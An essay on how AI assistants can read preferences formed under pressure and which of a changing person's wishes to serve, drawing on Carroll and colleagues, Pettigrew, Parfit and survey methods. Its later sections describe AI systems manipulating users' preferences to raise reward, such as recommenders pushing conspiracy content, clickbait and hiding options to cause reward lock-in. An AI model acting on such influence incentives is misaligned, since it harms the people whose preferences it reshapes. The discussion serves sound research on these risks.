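When strong feelings come and go, even a long record of choices can give the wrong ranking. Suppose Alice orders dinner 100 times. On 60 nights she prefers salad by 1 point and orders it. On the other 40, a craving makes her prefer the burger by 3 points, and she orders that. Counting orders puts salad first, but salad's average advantage is (60 × 1 − 40 × 3)/100 = −0.6 points, which puts the burger first. The Bradley-Terry formula would also wrongly put salad first, because it assumes that her preference varies symmetrically around its average.

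Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that response times can solve this problem without assuming anything about the shape of the wavering. They rely on the well-established finding that people choose faster when the difference in value between two options is larger. If Alice ordered burgers because of cravings, she would order them quickly and the salads slowly.

Let p be the share of choices that go to salad, with p above one half. Let F_salad(t) be the share of her salad choices that she made within t seconds, and F_burger(t) the same for burgers. Her choices reveal that salad ranks at least as high as the burger if, for every t,

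F_burger(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F_salad(t)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p simplifies the condition. Within any time limit, however short, she must have chosen salad at least as often as the burger. If she chose 20 salads and 10 burgers within two seconds, the condition holds for that limit. If she chose 6 salads and 24 burgers, it fails, and her 60 salads no longer show that she prefers salad, though they don't show that she prefers the burger either.

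Response times can also rank options that she has never chosen between, if we assume that her wavering is symmetrical. Say she picks curry over salad 80% of the time and curry over a burger 80% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that we should compare the (1 − p)/p percentile of her response times when she picked curry, where p is now curry's share of the choices. If that percentile, here the 25th, is four seconds against salad and two against the burger, then the burger is further below curry, so she prefers salad to the burger.

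The method recovers Alice's average ranking across all the recorded occasions, including those when she had cravings. It can't determine whether the cravings should count. It also works better for choices made under strong feelings than for choices made in a hurry, because a four-second limit would cut off the slow choices it depends on. Moreover, a fast choice isn't necessarily impulsive. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) warns against treating decision time as a direct sign of intuition or deliberation, partly because decision time also depends on how easy the options are to tell apart.

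*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a practical test. In the study, 30 people compared mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each feature. The paper reports that adding response and viewing times brought its model closer to people's preferences. An assistant on Alice's phone would have much messier data, because if she takes forty seconds to choose dinner, she may be torn or she may be crossing a road.

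### Questions that hide the answer

Waiting doesn't help with preference falsification, but survey researchers have methods that let people answer truthfully without exposing themselves. In randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, chance decides which question a person answers. Suppose a company wants to know how many employees want to stop having team lunches. Each employee privately uses a random device that selects the statement "I want the lunches to stop" with probability 0.7 and the opposite statement with probability 0.3. The employee then says whether the selected statement is true, and the company sees only the yes or no.

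If π is the share who want the lunches to stop, the share of yes answers is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π). If 42% say yes, then

π = (0.42 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.30

So 30% want the lunches to stop, but nobody can tell who they are. This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With these numbers, the company would need about seven times as many people to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answered honestly. People also have to understand, follow and trust the procedure, and some will say no whatever result the device gives.

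A list experiment does something similar with counting. Researchers show one random group four harmless statements and ask each person how many are true of them, but not which ones. Another random group sees the same four plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the sensitive statement is true of about 30% of people. This estimate is also rough. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of one statement, its 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Anyone for whom all five statements are true would also reveal their answer to the sensitive one by saying "five".

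In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments to check whether Russians were telling pollsters the truth about supporting Vladimir Putin. They estimated his support in early 2015 at about 80%, within ten points of the result from direct questions. Even that gap may overstate how much people were lying, because tests with harmless statements suggested that the list format may lower estimates slightly.

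These methods are designed for groups, so an assistant would learn little about Alice from them. If 30% of her colleagues want to stop the lunches, a yes from her under Warner's procedure raises the probability that she is one of them from 30% to only 50%. The assistant could repeat the question until it was sure of her view, but the procedure would then no longer protect her. A developer could use the methods to find out on which subjects users hide their wishes. For Alice, a private conversation is more useful, provided that it really is private. If her employer supplies the assistant and can read the logs, she has good reason to keep praising the steakhouse.

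### Imagining that the constraint is gone

To find out whether Alice's preference depends on a lack of options, the assistant can ask what she would choose if she had more, for example, "Which shift would you want if childcare were free?" To check for social pressure, it can ask, "Where would you eat if you were going alone?" If her answer changes, the assistant has learned which constraint affects her preference and can watch for it.

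If it stays the same, the assistant has learned less, because deeply adaptive preferences may survive the question. People find it hard to imagine a life they have never had. The question also has the weaknesses of any hypothetical one. For example, Alice may say she would take a day job because she thinks a good mother would say so. A real trial, such as a fortnight of day shifts while a relative is visiting, is better evidence, but it is rarely available, and the most important constraints are usually the hardest to lift.

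Offering the choice also takes tact, because someone who has accepted a limitation may not want an assistant that keeps asking what they would do without it.

### Instructions written in advance

People with severe mental illness can sometimes foresee a state in which they won't be able to explain what they want. While well, they can write a psychiatric advance directive setting out which treatments, hospitals and contacts they would want in a crisis, which elicits their preferences before they are under pressure.

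Few people write a psychiatric advance directive without help. In a trial by Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2006) with 469 patients, 61% of those offered a session with a trained facilitator completed a directive, compared with 3% of the others. Most patients who completed one refused particular drugs and named hospitals they preferred, and none refused all treatment. Their directives therefore contained details that a person in crisis might be unable to give and that their doctors couldn't have guessed.

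The empathy gap affects directives too, since people write them while calm for a time when they will be distressed. Someone who has been through several crises can draw on experience, but a first directive is partly a guess. Directives can also go out of date as treatments and relationships change. An assistant could help by asking the person to review the directive after each episode, while the memory is fresh.

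A milder version could cover ordinary pressures. Alice might tell her assistant that she usually regrets ordering anything with chips after a double shift, or that she means it when she says she wants to be left alone. Such a note helps the assistant interpret what she says later, but whether it should ever override what she says is a separate question.

### Proposals for AI systems

Some researchers want AI systems to detect pressure as it happens. *Inside Deception*, by Peta Masters and colleagues, is a short paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). It outlines an AI that would model how a person responds to manipulation and warn them when someone may be deceiving them. One of the signs it would look for is urgency, which the researchers propose to measure with a formula from earlier work:

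time pressure = J × (time required − time available) / time required

J converts the result to whatever scale people use to rate how pressed they feel. If Alice needs ten minutes to compare two phone contracts and the seller gives her four, she is short by 0.6 of the time she needs, or 6 on a scale where having no time scores 10. In the earlier study of 197 people, this formula fitted better than the plain difference or the plain ratio. Masters and colleagues suggest using it for scarcity as well, with amounts in place of times, and adding heart rate or phrases such as "only one left" as signals.

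The formula estimates how hurried Alice is likely to feel, not how far her choice departs from what she wants. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, the same four-second limit changed choices about losses but not choices about gains. An assistant that discounted every hurried answer equally would have been wrong about the gains. The time a decision requires is also difficult to estimate, since Alice may need ten minutes for a contract she has never seen and ten seconds to renew one she likes. The paper proposes the measure but reports no test of it.

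There is better evidence on how hurried people use an AI's advice. In a second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 316 people, those under time pressure relied too heavily on recommendations that the AI showed before they had decided. This suggests that an assistant should ask a hurried person what they want before suggesting anything, because otherwise they may just repeat its suggestion.

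Most of the other methods are untested with AI assistants. Cooling-off periods, randomised response, list experiments and advance directives come from settings where people deal with sellers, pollsters or doctors. Nobody yet knows whether Alice would find it helpful or infuriating if an assistant waited before acting on her midnight instructions, or whether people falsify their preferences less to a machine than to a person.

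### When pressure reveals a lasting wish

Suppose Alice has been turning down weekend shifts for months to visit her mother, and has looked up train times to her mother's town on most Fridays. One evening her mother goes into hospital. At two in the morning, frightened and exhausted, Alice tells her assistant to start looking for jobs in the town. An assistant trained to discount wishes formed under pressure would ignore this request, even though the fright may only have made her admit something she already wanted.

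A request made under pressure is weaker evidence of a lasting wish than a calm one, but it is still evidence. Suppose the assistant thinks, from Alice's past behaviour, that there is a 20% chance she has a lasting wish to move, and that if she does, she would ask for this 90% of the time. If she doesn't, she might still ask 5% of the time when calm and 30% of the time on a night like this. A calm request would raise the probability to 82%, while the request at two in the morning raises it to 43%. That is a good reason to save some job advertisements and bring up the subject the following week, but not enough to justify handing in her notice. If she then asks again when calm, and the two requests are independent, the probability rises to 93%.

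Pressure can even make a statement more convincing, if the person is speaking against it. When Alice orders a salad in front of friends who tease her about salads, her order is better evidence that she wants one than if she had ordered it alone. Similarly, someone who tells their family that they want to leave the family business probably means it.

*When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* cites a study by Chen and Krajbich in which time pressure amplified people's existing biases in choices that affected others. If this holds more widely, a quick answer may show someone's initial leaning more clearly than a slow one does. But the person might reject that leaning after a moment's thought, and the finding doesn't show that it lasts.

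Waiting until someone is calm to ask what they want can also be a mistake. Suppose Alice's mother is in the hospital, and applications for a job nearby close at nine the next morning. If an assistant waits two weeks to ask Alice again whether she wants to apply, she will miss the deadline, and the assistant will have made the decision for her. It could instead prepare the application that night and ask her at eight whether to submit it, since she can still withdraw it once her mother is home.

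## Should an AI serve a person's earlier wish or the later one?

Even if the evidence makes it clear that Alice has changed her mind, it may not be clear what her assistant should do. Suppose she told the assistant in January to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and in June she asks for a burger. She is calm when she asks, she knows the risks, and nobody is pressuring her. Both wishes are sincere, but the assistant can follow only one.

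### A model of a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues modeled such conflicts mathematically as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. This extends the ordinary Markov decision process, the standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning. In the ordinary version, an AI observes the state of the world and takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and a reward function scores the step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

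The dynamic-reward version has five parts:

- states (s), which describe the world outside the person
- cognitive states (θ), which include the person's preferences, beliefs and moods
- actions (a), which the AI can take
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each new state and each new cognitive state after an action
- a reward function R_θ for every cognitive state

Each reward function can score any step, including steps the person lives through in a different cognitive state, so Alice in January can have a view about eating a burger in June.

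Sometimes one policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. For example, Alice wanted her dinner delivered hot in January and still does in June, so the assistant has no conflict to resolve. The researchers call a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to all of these states, as in the burger example.

Even if we count θ as part of the world and use a single reward function that depends on it, someone still has to decide which version of Alice should judge each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that once anyone has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, so the hard part is choosing the rule. This difficulty arises even though their model assumes that the AI knows exactly how the person judges everything and how they will change, so better ways of measuring preferences wouldn't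 remove it.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a recommender system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his ordinary self. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows.

| | Does nothing | Shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | +10 | −100 |
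| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Bob's current preference is never to see this content, even if he becomes a believer, but as a believer he would always want to see it. Over ten steps, the AI's best policy depends on whether the score uses his current preferences or those he would have as a believer.

| Whose preferences count | Total if it never shows them | Total if it always shows them | Best policy |
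|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 | Never |
| Bob's current ones at each step | 100 | 800 | Always |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 | Always |

In the second row, the first exposure scores −100 because Bob still hates the content, but the next nine score +100 each. In the third row, even the first exposure scores +100, because Bob is a believer by the time he looks back on it.

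A defender of current preferences could reply that if the scores are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. That assumes a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, and Carroll and colleagues give an example that makes this hard to accept. In it, both versions of a person want the AI to leave them alone. The original gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for interference, while the version that interference creates gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for interference. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50 points, and interfering at every step but the last earns 185. An AI that maximised current scores would therefore act against the wishes of both versions, only because the second version gives higher scores.

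Letting Bob adjust his scores wouldn't help. If he knew how the AI worked, he could change the score for his objection from −100 to −10,000 to protect himself. But the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and this could go on forever.

### Reward lock-in

Serving Bob's initial preferences gives the result most people would want, but only because the AI met him before he became a conspiracy theorist. If it had met him afterwards, the same rule would lead it to keep showing him conspiracy content, and to show him more if he lost interest, to bring him back. Holding a person to preferences recorded before they changed their mind is called "reward lock-in", a term adapted from "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could freeze the values of a whole society.

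Asking Bob again every month might not free him. If the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will say each time that he wants to stay one.

Lock-in can also begin before the person has changed. The researchers describe a cooking game in which a player at first enjoys only delivering finished plates, but handling onions leads the player to enjoy that too. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences has a reason to keep the player from handling the first onion, even when using it would raise the player's score, because a player who likes onions will deliver fewer plates. Alice's assistant would do something similar if it hid a Korean restaurant from her because she might come to like it more than her salads.

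### Derek, who wants to be a poet

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

An assistant that serves Derek's initial wish will push him into poetry and keep pushing once he is a poet, even though he then scores every step at −10. The assistant still uses the ambitious Derek's scores, so it would act the same way however miserable the later Derek was. This also shows that an AI can change someone's preferences while serving the old ones, because carrying out Derek's first wish turns him against it.

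Many people would defend the assistant for first pushing Derek to write poetry. He said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and helping him try respects that wish. Urging him on years later, when he has tried it and wants to stop, is much harder to defend.

An AI that served Derek's current preferences would leave him alone, since the unhappy years would outweigh everything else. Serving his initial preferences would make him miserable. The reverse is true for Bob, who is protected if the AI serves his initial preferences but becomes a conspiracy theorist if it serves his current ones.

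### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. After exercising, she rates being nudged +100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her the next time she is tired.

Diana's scores and transitions are the same as Bob's, so a rule that looks only at these must give the same recommendation for both. But most people think the recommender should leave Bob alone, while many would want the trainer to nudge Diana.

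This argument depends on how little the model records. If it also recorded that Bob's new beliefs are false, or that Diana bought the trainer so that it would nag her, a rule could treat the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest also letting people score changes in their own preferences, as well as the AI's actions. They doubt that a developer could ever record everything relevant, though, and a system that talks to millions of people about politics, hobbies and health would encounter both kinds of case every day.

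### Eight objectives

The researchers compare eight possible objectives for an AI serving a person who may change. In the table, R_θ(t) is the score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to step t, and θ_0, θ_t and θ_H are the person's cognitive states at the start, at step t and at the end. In every row except the last, the AI picks the policy with the highest expected value of the formula.

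| Objective | Formula | Attraction | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum over t of R_θt(t) | Whoever lives through a moment judges it | Turning the person into someone easier to please can pay, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Sum over t of R_θH(t) | People often judge better in hindsight | Only the last version counts, so changing the person first can pay even more |
| Initial reward | Sum over t of R_θ0(t) | Changing the person doesn't change the judge | Lock-in, and possible misery later, as with Derek |
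| Natural shifts reward | Sum over t and θ of P(θ at step t if the AI does nothing) × R_θ(t) | Allows for changes that would have happened anyway | Ignores good changes that only the AI could bring about, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Sum over t of R_θt(t), using only policies that leave the person's development as it would have been | Rules out influence | Often leaves the AI nothing useful to do |
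| Myopic reward | R_θt(t), one step at a time | The AI doesn't plan to change anyone | Less capable, and can still change people for an immediate gain |
| Privileged reward | Sum over t of R_θ*(t), for one chosen state θ* | Works well if θ* is the right judge | Somebody has to choose θ* |
| ParetoUD | For every θ, expected total ≥ expected total under inaction, with no further improvement possible for one version except at another's expense | No version of the person loses | One version's objection can block everything |

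Final reward produces the oddest behaviour with Derek. The best policy is to make him a poet for every step but the last. Only his preferences at the end count, and by then he has gone back to admiring poets, so he approves of all the years he spent as one.

Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers match some of these objectives to existing systems. Real-time reward corresponds to recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time. Chatbots trained on people's comparisons of replies correspond to final reward if each word counts as a step, and to myopic reward if each reply does. Privileged reward covers proposals to follow what an idealised version of the person would want.

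### When every version has a veto

The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows an AI to influence a person under two conditions. The first, unambiguous desirability (the "UD"), requires that every version of the person the AI could bring about like its policy at least as much as inaction. The second, the "Pareto" condition, requires the AI to choose, among the policies that pass, one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. ParetoUD extends a test from the ethics of nudging, in which people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

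A rule that the AI should act only on preferences shared by a person's earlier and later selves works well when those selves disagree less. Suppose Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI could talk Taylor into either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor chose, but the undecided Taylor and both later selves agree that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career, though the rule doesn't determine which.

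Under this rule, the AI can't act on Bob at all. Ten steps of inaction are worth 100 points to him as he is now. One exposure would replace a +10 with a −100 and bring the total down to −10, so he vetoes it. The same calculation rules out even one nudge from Diana's trainer, however grateful she would be. The more versions of a person an AI could bring about, the more likely it is that one of them objects.

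The result also depends on what counts as inaction, which the researchers admit is hard to define in practice. The rule was meant to avoid taking sides, but it favours whichever Alice wants the default. If inaction means that no burger order goes through, then ordering needs everyone's agreement, and the Alice of January vetoes it. If inaction means that the app places any order she types, as an ordinary app would, then refusing needs everyone's agreement, and the Alice of June vetoes that.

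Carroll and colleagues show that each of these eight objectives fails in at least one small invented example. They don't prove that every possible objective must fail, but they conclude that there may be no definitive answer. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends who change their minds without a theory of how to do so.

### Binding yourself in advance

Alice's January instruction was an attempt to bind her later self, and economists and philosophers have long defended such attempts. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that people can abandon their own plans just because a distant temptation is now close, as most of the employees who had planned to eat fruit did in the snack experiment. The exception is someone for whom each extra day of delay reduces an outcome's value by the same percentage. Strotz said everyone else could cope by committing themselves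 in advance or by considering only plans they would actually follow. Alice could tell her assistant to refuse burgers on Fridays, or she could accept that she will order one and eat lighter lunches that week.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster takes an example of commitment from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him. Elster sees this as a rational way to deal with irrationality that a person can foresee in themselves.

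The crew can easily choose Ulysses' earlier wish because he knew what would affect him, knew that it would pass, and could expect to be grateful afterwards. He disagrees only while he is under the Sirens' influence. Alice's instruction has the same authority when she asks for a burger at the end of a double shift, if that is the kind of request she had in mind. But her instruction covered every future request, including any she might make after months of thought, and she would not later be grateful for being held to it then.

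A machine may be better than a person at holding someone to a commitment. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people often ask friends to enforce their rules. But friends can give in. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI can commit itself credibly to a plan, as long as the person can't switch it off. Even then, Alice can order the burger through another app.

### A promise to someone who has changed

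In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case very close to Alice's. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. In middle age, he asks her to consent. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel unable to agree, because the young man who could have released her from the promise no longer exists.

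Parfit's reason was that what matters between a person's younger and older selves is how strongly shared memories, beliefs, intentions and character connect them. If the connection is weak enough, the older man can't release his wife from a promise she made to the younger one, any more than a stranger could.

If the assistant counts as having made a promise in January, it is in the wife's position. But Alice hasn't become a different person, in Parfit's sense, after five months of salads. She still has her memories of January and most of her values, so she is the right person to release the assistant from the instruction. On this argument, her earlier wish would bind the assistant more strongly only if she had changed almost beyond recognition.

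### Temptation and past desires

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) adds a distinction to consider before weighing a person's earlier wish against the later one. Bill has been an atheist all his life and values facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants to call a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, goes to the Vatican as an art lover, is profoundly moved by a statue, and converts. On the way home she is fatally injured in an accident, and she too asks for a priest.

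Economists often treat temptation as a brief change of preferences, which would mean that Bill and Brenda have both changed. Pettigrew disagrees, because a tempted person feels pulled two ways and someone whose values had switched would not. In his view, Bill still has his old values but fear interferes with his acting on them, while Brenda's values have changed. If Alice is like Bill when she asks for a burger, her preference from January is the only one the assistant has to serve, but if she is like Brenda, there is also a new one.

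If Alice is like Brenda, does it still matter what she wanted in January? When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not the desire lasted. He wondered if that gave him any reason to write poems after the desire had gone. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base decisions partly on what one wanted ten years earlier.

Pettigrew argues that past wishes can count. In one example, Roshni's late grandmother worked long hours and gave up her own interests so that Roshni could have a good education, and she wanted Roshni to go to university. Nobody would think Roshni unreasonable for letting that wish tip a close decision. In another, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, missed time with friends to practise, and studied hard so that she would have other skills to live on. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and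 she now wants to study physics. Her younger self's sacrifices for music helped her get into university, so Pettigrew thinks she may give that self's wishes some weight, as Roshni does her grandmother's.

The comparison is persuasive about sacrifice but leaves out an important difference, since Blandine changed her mind and Roshni's grandmother never did. Pettigrew replies that each past Blandine, like the grandmother, kept her values for as long as she existed. Someone who thinks of Blandine as one person who has learned something about herself won't accept that, and will see the old wish as a mistake she has corrected.

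### Changes that nobody can judge beforehand

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices where the earlier person can't know what they are choosing, unlike the two Alices, who both know what a burger is like. Someone who has never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for them, and having a child may also change what they care about most. Paul argues that such people can't choose in the usual way, by comparing how much they would value each outcome, but can ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

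This weakens the case for an AI following either wish, because the person formed the earlier one without knowing what they were refusing or requesting, and the later one after the experience had already changed them.

Pettigrew thinks ordinary decision theory can handle this. People can treat their future values as uncertain and estimate them from what happened to others. Paul objects that this amounts to deciding by other people's values, which would alienate the person from their own choice. The objection is stronger when an AI does the estimating. Alice's assistant might have statistics on how thousands of new parents felt a year later, and it could easily give them far more weight than the little she can say about herself.

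Feeling glad afterwards is not a reliable test either. Pettigrew gives the example of someone choosing between two books, who will get so caught up in whichever one they read that they end up preferring it. They will be glad of either choice, so they can't use gladness to decide. Alice may likewise be glad of the burger if she gets it, and glad of her willpower if she doesn't. In other cases people will regret either choice. For example, a novelist whose standards would rise as she wrote would regret writing her book, but she would also regret not writing it.

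### Weighing Alice's two wishes

If neither wish wins outright, an assistant could give some weight to each. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a kind of company whose members are their past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive and decides on behalf of them all. It should choose the action with the highest value of

sum over possible outcomes of [probability × sum over selves of (weight × that self's value for the outcome)]

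where the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a burger tonight, compared with refusing, is worth −6 to Alice in January, +5 to Alice now, and −2 to Alice next year, when she will slightly regret it. Assume the outcome is certain, so we can ignore the probabilities.

| | Alice in January | Alice now | Alice next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the burger | −6 | +5 | −2 | |
| Weights that favour the present | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +1.4 |
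| Weights that count January equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

With the first set of weights, the assistant should order the burger because the weighted sum is positive: 0.2 × (−6) + 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.4. With the second set, it should refuse. If next year's Alice keeps her weight of 0.2, the assistant should switch from ordering to refusing when the weight of January's Alice rises above about 0.33.

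The probabilities come from what Alice believes now, even when the values are her earlier ones. This matters if her January wish rested on a bad test result that turned out to be wrong. The assistant should then apply her January values to what she knows in June. If a burger would have bothered her much less with a clean result, say −1 instead of −6, the second set of weights gives +1.2 and the assistant should order it. Some conflicts between an earlier and a later wish disappear this way, because the person has learned something but their values haven't changed.

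The three values also have to be on the same scale, and Alice's choices don't determine one. If the assistant measured her January values in units a third of the size, −6 would become −18, and even the weights that favour the present would give an average of −1.0. Pettigrew compares averaging values from different scales to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and some in Fahrenheit. He spends a chapter on ways to find a common scale, but an assistant would struggle to apply any of them with only a typed instruction from January and a typed order from June.

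The answer can also depend on how much detail the assistant uses to describe the options. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If the options are just adopting or not adopting, adopting wins by 2 to 1. If they also specify whether Sophie turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and how the parent's values would change as they found out, adopting loses by 0 to 1, even though the person's beliefs and values are the same in both calculations. Pettigrew recommends describing the options in enough detail to cover everything that any of the selves cares about. For Alice, "a burger" might have to become "a burger with her colleagues, after a clean test result".

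### What could fix the weights?

The obvious objection is that the outcome depends entirely on the weights, and there is no basis for choosing them. Anyone can choose the first set if they want Alice to have her burger, or the second if they want her to keep to her diet.

Pettigrew largely accepts this. He finds that reason alone requires few rules about how people weigh their past, present and future selves, and those few are closer to moral rules. He denies, for example, that people must weigh all their selves equally, because that could force them to act on values they no longer recognise as their own. But he thinks there are still good reasons to choose some weights over others, most of which concern Parfit's idea of connection. A past or future self can deserve more weight because it shares the present self's memories and beliefs, because it has the same values, or because its sacrifices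 benefit the present self. In the last case, he argues, the present self can even be obliged to give it some weight.

In January Alice gave up food she enjoyed, and if her cholesterol has fallen, she is benefiting from that sacrifice now. That is a reason to give her January wish more weight than she might casually give it now. However, nobody can say whether five months of salads should raise that weight to 0.25 or to 0.4, and the decision depends on which.

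Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's theory is a significant step forward but raise two further problems. First, people who reset the weights at every decision may make plans and then abandon them, as Strotz described. Second, it is unclear how to separate the weights from the values. When Bob gives −100 to becoming a conspiracy theorist, he has presumably already considered how happy that future Bob would be, so giving future Bob his own weight would count him twice.

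A person's connection to their earlier self can also support either wish. According to Parfit, the less connected the nobleman is to his younger self, the less right he has to release his wife from her promise. According to Pettigrew, the less connected he is, the less weight he needs to give his younger self when he decides what to do. An assistant has reason to think in both ways, since it accepted Alice's instruction in January and acts on her behalf in June. If she had changed enormously, it would be harder for her to cancel the assistant's duty to the earlier Alice, but the earlier Alice's wishes would also matter less.

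Pettigrew wrote his theory for people making their own decisions, and for them his reply is reasonable. Someone can decide what they owe their younger self, and even if the answer is a little arbitrary, it is their own. An assistant that chose the weights for Alice would be making that judgement in her place. If it asked her for the weights instead, the Alice of June would answer, and she could set January's weight to zero. The Alice of January would have set it close to 1, which is more or less what she did when she told the assistant to refuse any future request.

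### Adding conditions on how people change

*Constructive Alignment*, a later formal paper, also models the AI's actions as affecting both the world and the person, but it treats alignment as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. It aims mainly to govern the whole path that someone's preferences take, and only secondarily to satisfy them at any one moment. A good path should be coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and empowering under uncertainty, and the person should endorse it on reflection.

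Conditions like these would help with Bob, who isn't well informed, however pleased he is, because a recommender has fed him conspiracy theories. They could also distinguish him from Diana, who might endorse her trainer's nudges on reflection. They would help less with Derek, who knows that poetry may make him unhappy and wants it anyway. Alice could meet all the conditions if she kept to her diet. She could also meet them if she decided, after a clean test result and some thought, that a weekly burger with her colleagues was worth it, so her assistant would still need another way to choose between her earlier and later wishes.

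## What if the AI itself caused the change?

It also matters where Alice's later wish came from. Suppose that, starting in March, her assistant puts a picture of a burger at the top of the screen every Friday because she orders faster when it does. By June she sincerely wants burgers. If the pictures caused that wish, the assistant is now following a preference it created.

### Influence compared with what?

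Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences someone when it changes how their cognitive state is likely to develop, compared with its natural development if the AI had done nothing. Alice's friends would have teased her about her salads anyway, so their teasing is part of her natural development. If she would have tired of salad in just the same way without the pictures, the assistant hasn't influenced her.

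Nobody can observe this comparison directly, because Alice can't live through the spring twice, but an experiment can estimate it for a group. Suppose a developer shows burger pictures to a random half of its users, and 30% of that half want a weekly burger by June, compared with 20% of the other half. If the pictures didn't put anyone off burgers, they caused the preference in a third of the people in the first group who want a weekly burger. The developer still can't tell whether Alice belongs to that third.

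Doing nothing is also hard to define here, because without the assistant Alice would probably order through a delivery app that also shows burger pictures. *Constructive Alignment* lets the baseline depend on the setting, and suggests a human tutor as the baseline for an AI that teaches. Other users complicate the baseline too, because if the assistant has made all of Alice's colleagues keener on burgers, it would have some influence on her at lunch even if she had never used it.

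### When changing someone pays

An AI has an influence incentive when all the policies that are best under its objective involve influencing the person. The incentive comes from the objective, so it can exist even if nobody at the company wants it.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about one such case. A person starts with one reward function, and the AI can take an action that permanently switches them to another. The setting is deterministic, and the AI maximises real-time reward, the total of the scores the person gives at each moment. If the long-run average score the AI could get after the switch is clearly higher than the best it can get without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch, provided the AI plans far enough ahead.

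The reason is that the loss from changing someone is limited, while the gain keeps accumulating. Suppose Alice scores her dinners 6 on average, and would score them 8 if she stopped worrying about her health. Talking her out of the worry takes 30 dinners, which she scores only 2 each. That loses 120 points, which the gain of 2 points a dinner recovers after another 60 dinners. An assistant that plans 60 dinners ahead does best to leave her alone, but one that plans a year ahead does best to change her. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, planning three steps ahead is enough to make changing him the better choice.

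The theorem means that a developer can't count on the losses from manipulation outweighing the gains. It doesn't show that real assistants manipulate people, because it assumes just two reward functions and a system capable of finding the higher-scoring plan. Nor does it show that the change is bad, since the system would also do better by teaching Alice to cook if that raised her scores.

### Why short horizons don't solve it

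One remedy is to make the AI look only one step ahead. This rules out influence that takes many steps and gives the gains from any influence no time to build up. But the AI also misses harm that comes later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which increases engagement now but reduces the user's trust in the recommender later.

Suppose a trusting user gives 5 points of engagement for a good video and 8 for clickbait, while a disillusioned user gives 2 and 3. One piece of clickbait permanently disillusions a user. A system that considers only the next video will show clickbait every time and collect 8 + 9 × 3 = 35 points over ten videos. Showing only good videos would earn 50. A system that planned all ten together would show nine good videos and then one piece of clickbait. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

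A shorter horizon can therefore remove one incentive to influence the person and create another. A developer would have to know which kinds of influence are possible before choosing the horizon's length.

### Penalising a recommender for the changes it causes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate a recommender's influence on users' preferences before anyone deploys it. The method trains a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model learns how preferences change in response to content, so it can simulate how they would change under a new recommender. To approximate how preferences would develop naturally, the method simulates users who see randomly selected content.

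They then train the new recommender on the sum of three scores. The scores measure how engaging the chosen content is to the user now, how engaging it would be if the user still had their original preferences, and how engaging it would be if the user had the preferences they would have developed under the random selection.

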